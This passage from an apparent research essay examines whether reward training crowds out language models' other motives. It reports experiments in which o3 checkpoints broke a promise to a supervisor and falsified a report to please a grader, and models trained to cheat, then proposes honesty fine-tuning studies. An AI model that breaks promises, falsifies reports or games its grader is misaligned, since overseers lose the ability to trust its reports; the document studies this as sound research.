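The researchers needed two opposed preferences because models inferred one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership must favour it too. Language models can evidently do some of the reasoning that Bénabou and Tirole's pupil does when he wonders why he is being offered a bonus.

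The team applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
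|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could escape bad consequences by falsifying a report. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect in the open model gpt-oss-120b, whose preference for the grader's style of code rose from 33 points to 86. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

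These results weaken the argument that a trained machine would nearly always be wrong to conclude "I did it for the reward". The late copy of o3 would have been partly right. But the tests covered coding and a few related tasks, the copies were not finished products, and the definition covers any model whose behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants, for whatever reason.

These results do not show crowding out, because a model could come to care more about the grader without caring less about users, just as the machine in the toy example could acquire a second motive and keep the first. To show that training had weakened the model's other motives, the researchers would have to measure those motives when the model believed that no grader was involved. Their comparisons between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law come closest, since they leave out the grader.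 If o3 had lost a concern for users during training, its preference for users over the invented law should have shrunk. The preferences in these comparisons changed little, but they were near zero throughout, so on this measure o3 had hardly any concern for users to lose.

### Promises of money in the prompt

A prompt can also offer payment, which the model reads about before it acts. *Motivation in Large Language Models* tested ten prompt framings on five models, with more than 1,300 small tasks. One framing promised $1,000 for success, another threatened a loss of money, and others appealed to purpose or guilt or called the task pointless. The models rated their motivation out of 100, chose between pairs of tasks, and carried out tasks, and another language model graded the results.

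The discouraging framings lowered the ratings by more than the encouraging ones raised them. The promise of money also made models more likely to choose a task, but its effect on the work was less consistent. Some models put in more effort and did slightly better, while others did not. The threat of a loss worked better than the promise of a gain in four of the five models. Telling a model that its work was meaningless reliably made the work worse.

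These results don't show crowding out, because the models never faced a task for which an earlier reward had been withdrawn. Nearly every test took place in a fresh session, and a model has no memory of earlier sessions unless someone supplies it. The promise of a reward also didn't change the models' parameters. An experimenter could look for an after-effect within one conversation by promising money for the first few tasks, announcing that the money had run out, and offering another task of the same kind. The model could then see its own paid work, which would put it in much the same position as Bem's observer. But it would also see the announcement, and might write what a disappointed worker would write.

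That possibility affects the whole study. The researchers had 162 people judge samples from 60 of the tasks. Some rated how motivated a typical person would be to do them, and the others rated how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for people and at 0.39 with those for AI systems. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people would expect of a person but not of an AI system. Models that have learned from human writing may reproduce human reactions to pay, including crowding out, without inferring anything about themselves.

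### Training with paid and unpaid prompts

To separate these explanations, researchers could take a model that is sometimes honest about its failures and fine-tune several copies on the same honest answers. One copy would be trained on prompts with no mention of money, another on prompts promising $100 for an honest answer, and a third on prompts promising $100 whatever the answer, like the flat two dollars that Deci paid students for turning up. Both promises mention the same amount, but only payment for honesty gives the model a reason to be honest. Before training, the researchers would adjust the wording until both promises produced equal honesty. Otherwise, the one that produced more honesty would inoculate better for purely mechanical reasons.

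All the copies would then answer new questions with no mention of money. If the models learn to be honest on cue, both promises should reduce unpaid honesty by about the same amount, whereas if they discount, only the promise of payment for honesty should reduce it. The researchers would also try prompts such as "There is no payment for honesty". A model that responds to the cue might become more honest when given this prompt, which would be hard to explain in any other way.

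Imitation needs a separate test, because human writing contains many stories of people corrupted by money, and a model could imitate them without drawing on its own record. Before training, half the copies of a model would read invented documents, like those Højmark and colleagues used, in which people paid for honesty become less honest once the pay stops. The other half would read that such people stay just as honest. If the models imitate people, their honesty when unpaid should match the account they read. The effect of conditional learning should be the same in both groups.

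Another set of documents could interfere with self-inference directly by reporting that evaluators had found the model honest by character, whether or not it was paid. Such reports might make any model more honest, so copies trained without promises would have to read them too.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of promise reduce unpaid honesty equally | Conditional learning |
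| Only payment for honesty reduces it, whatever the documents say about people | Self-inference |
| The reduction depends on what the documents say about people | Imitation |
| Documents about the model's character protect honesty more after paid training | Self-inference |

The researchers should also ask each copy why it answers honestly, as Betley and colleagues asked their models about risk. If the copies trained on payment for honesty mention money more often, and those that mention it most are also the least honest when they aren't paid, that would be some evidence for self-inference. It wouldn't be proof, because the same change in parameters could cause both the mentions of money and the dishonesty.

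Dubiński and colleagues found large differences between training runs, so each condition would need more than one run. If unpaid honesty varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 10-point difference 80 percent of the time would take about 17 runs per condition. A second round should replace the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, since both inoculation papers tested only training on ready-made answers. The training reward for honesty would be the same in every condition, so any difference in unpaid honesty would have to come from the prompts' wording about money.
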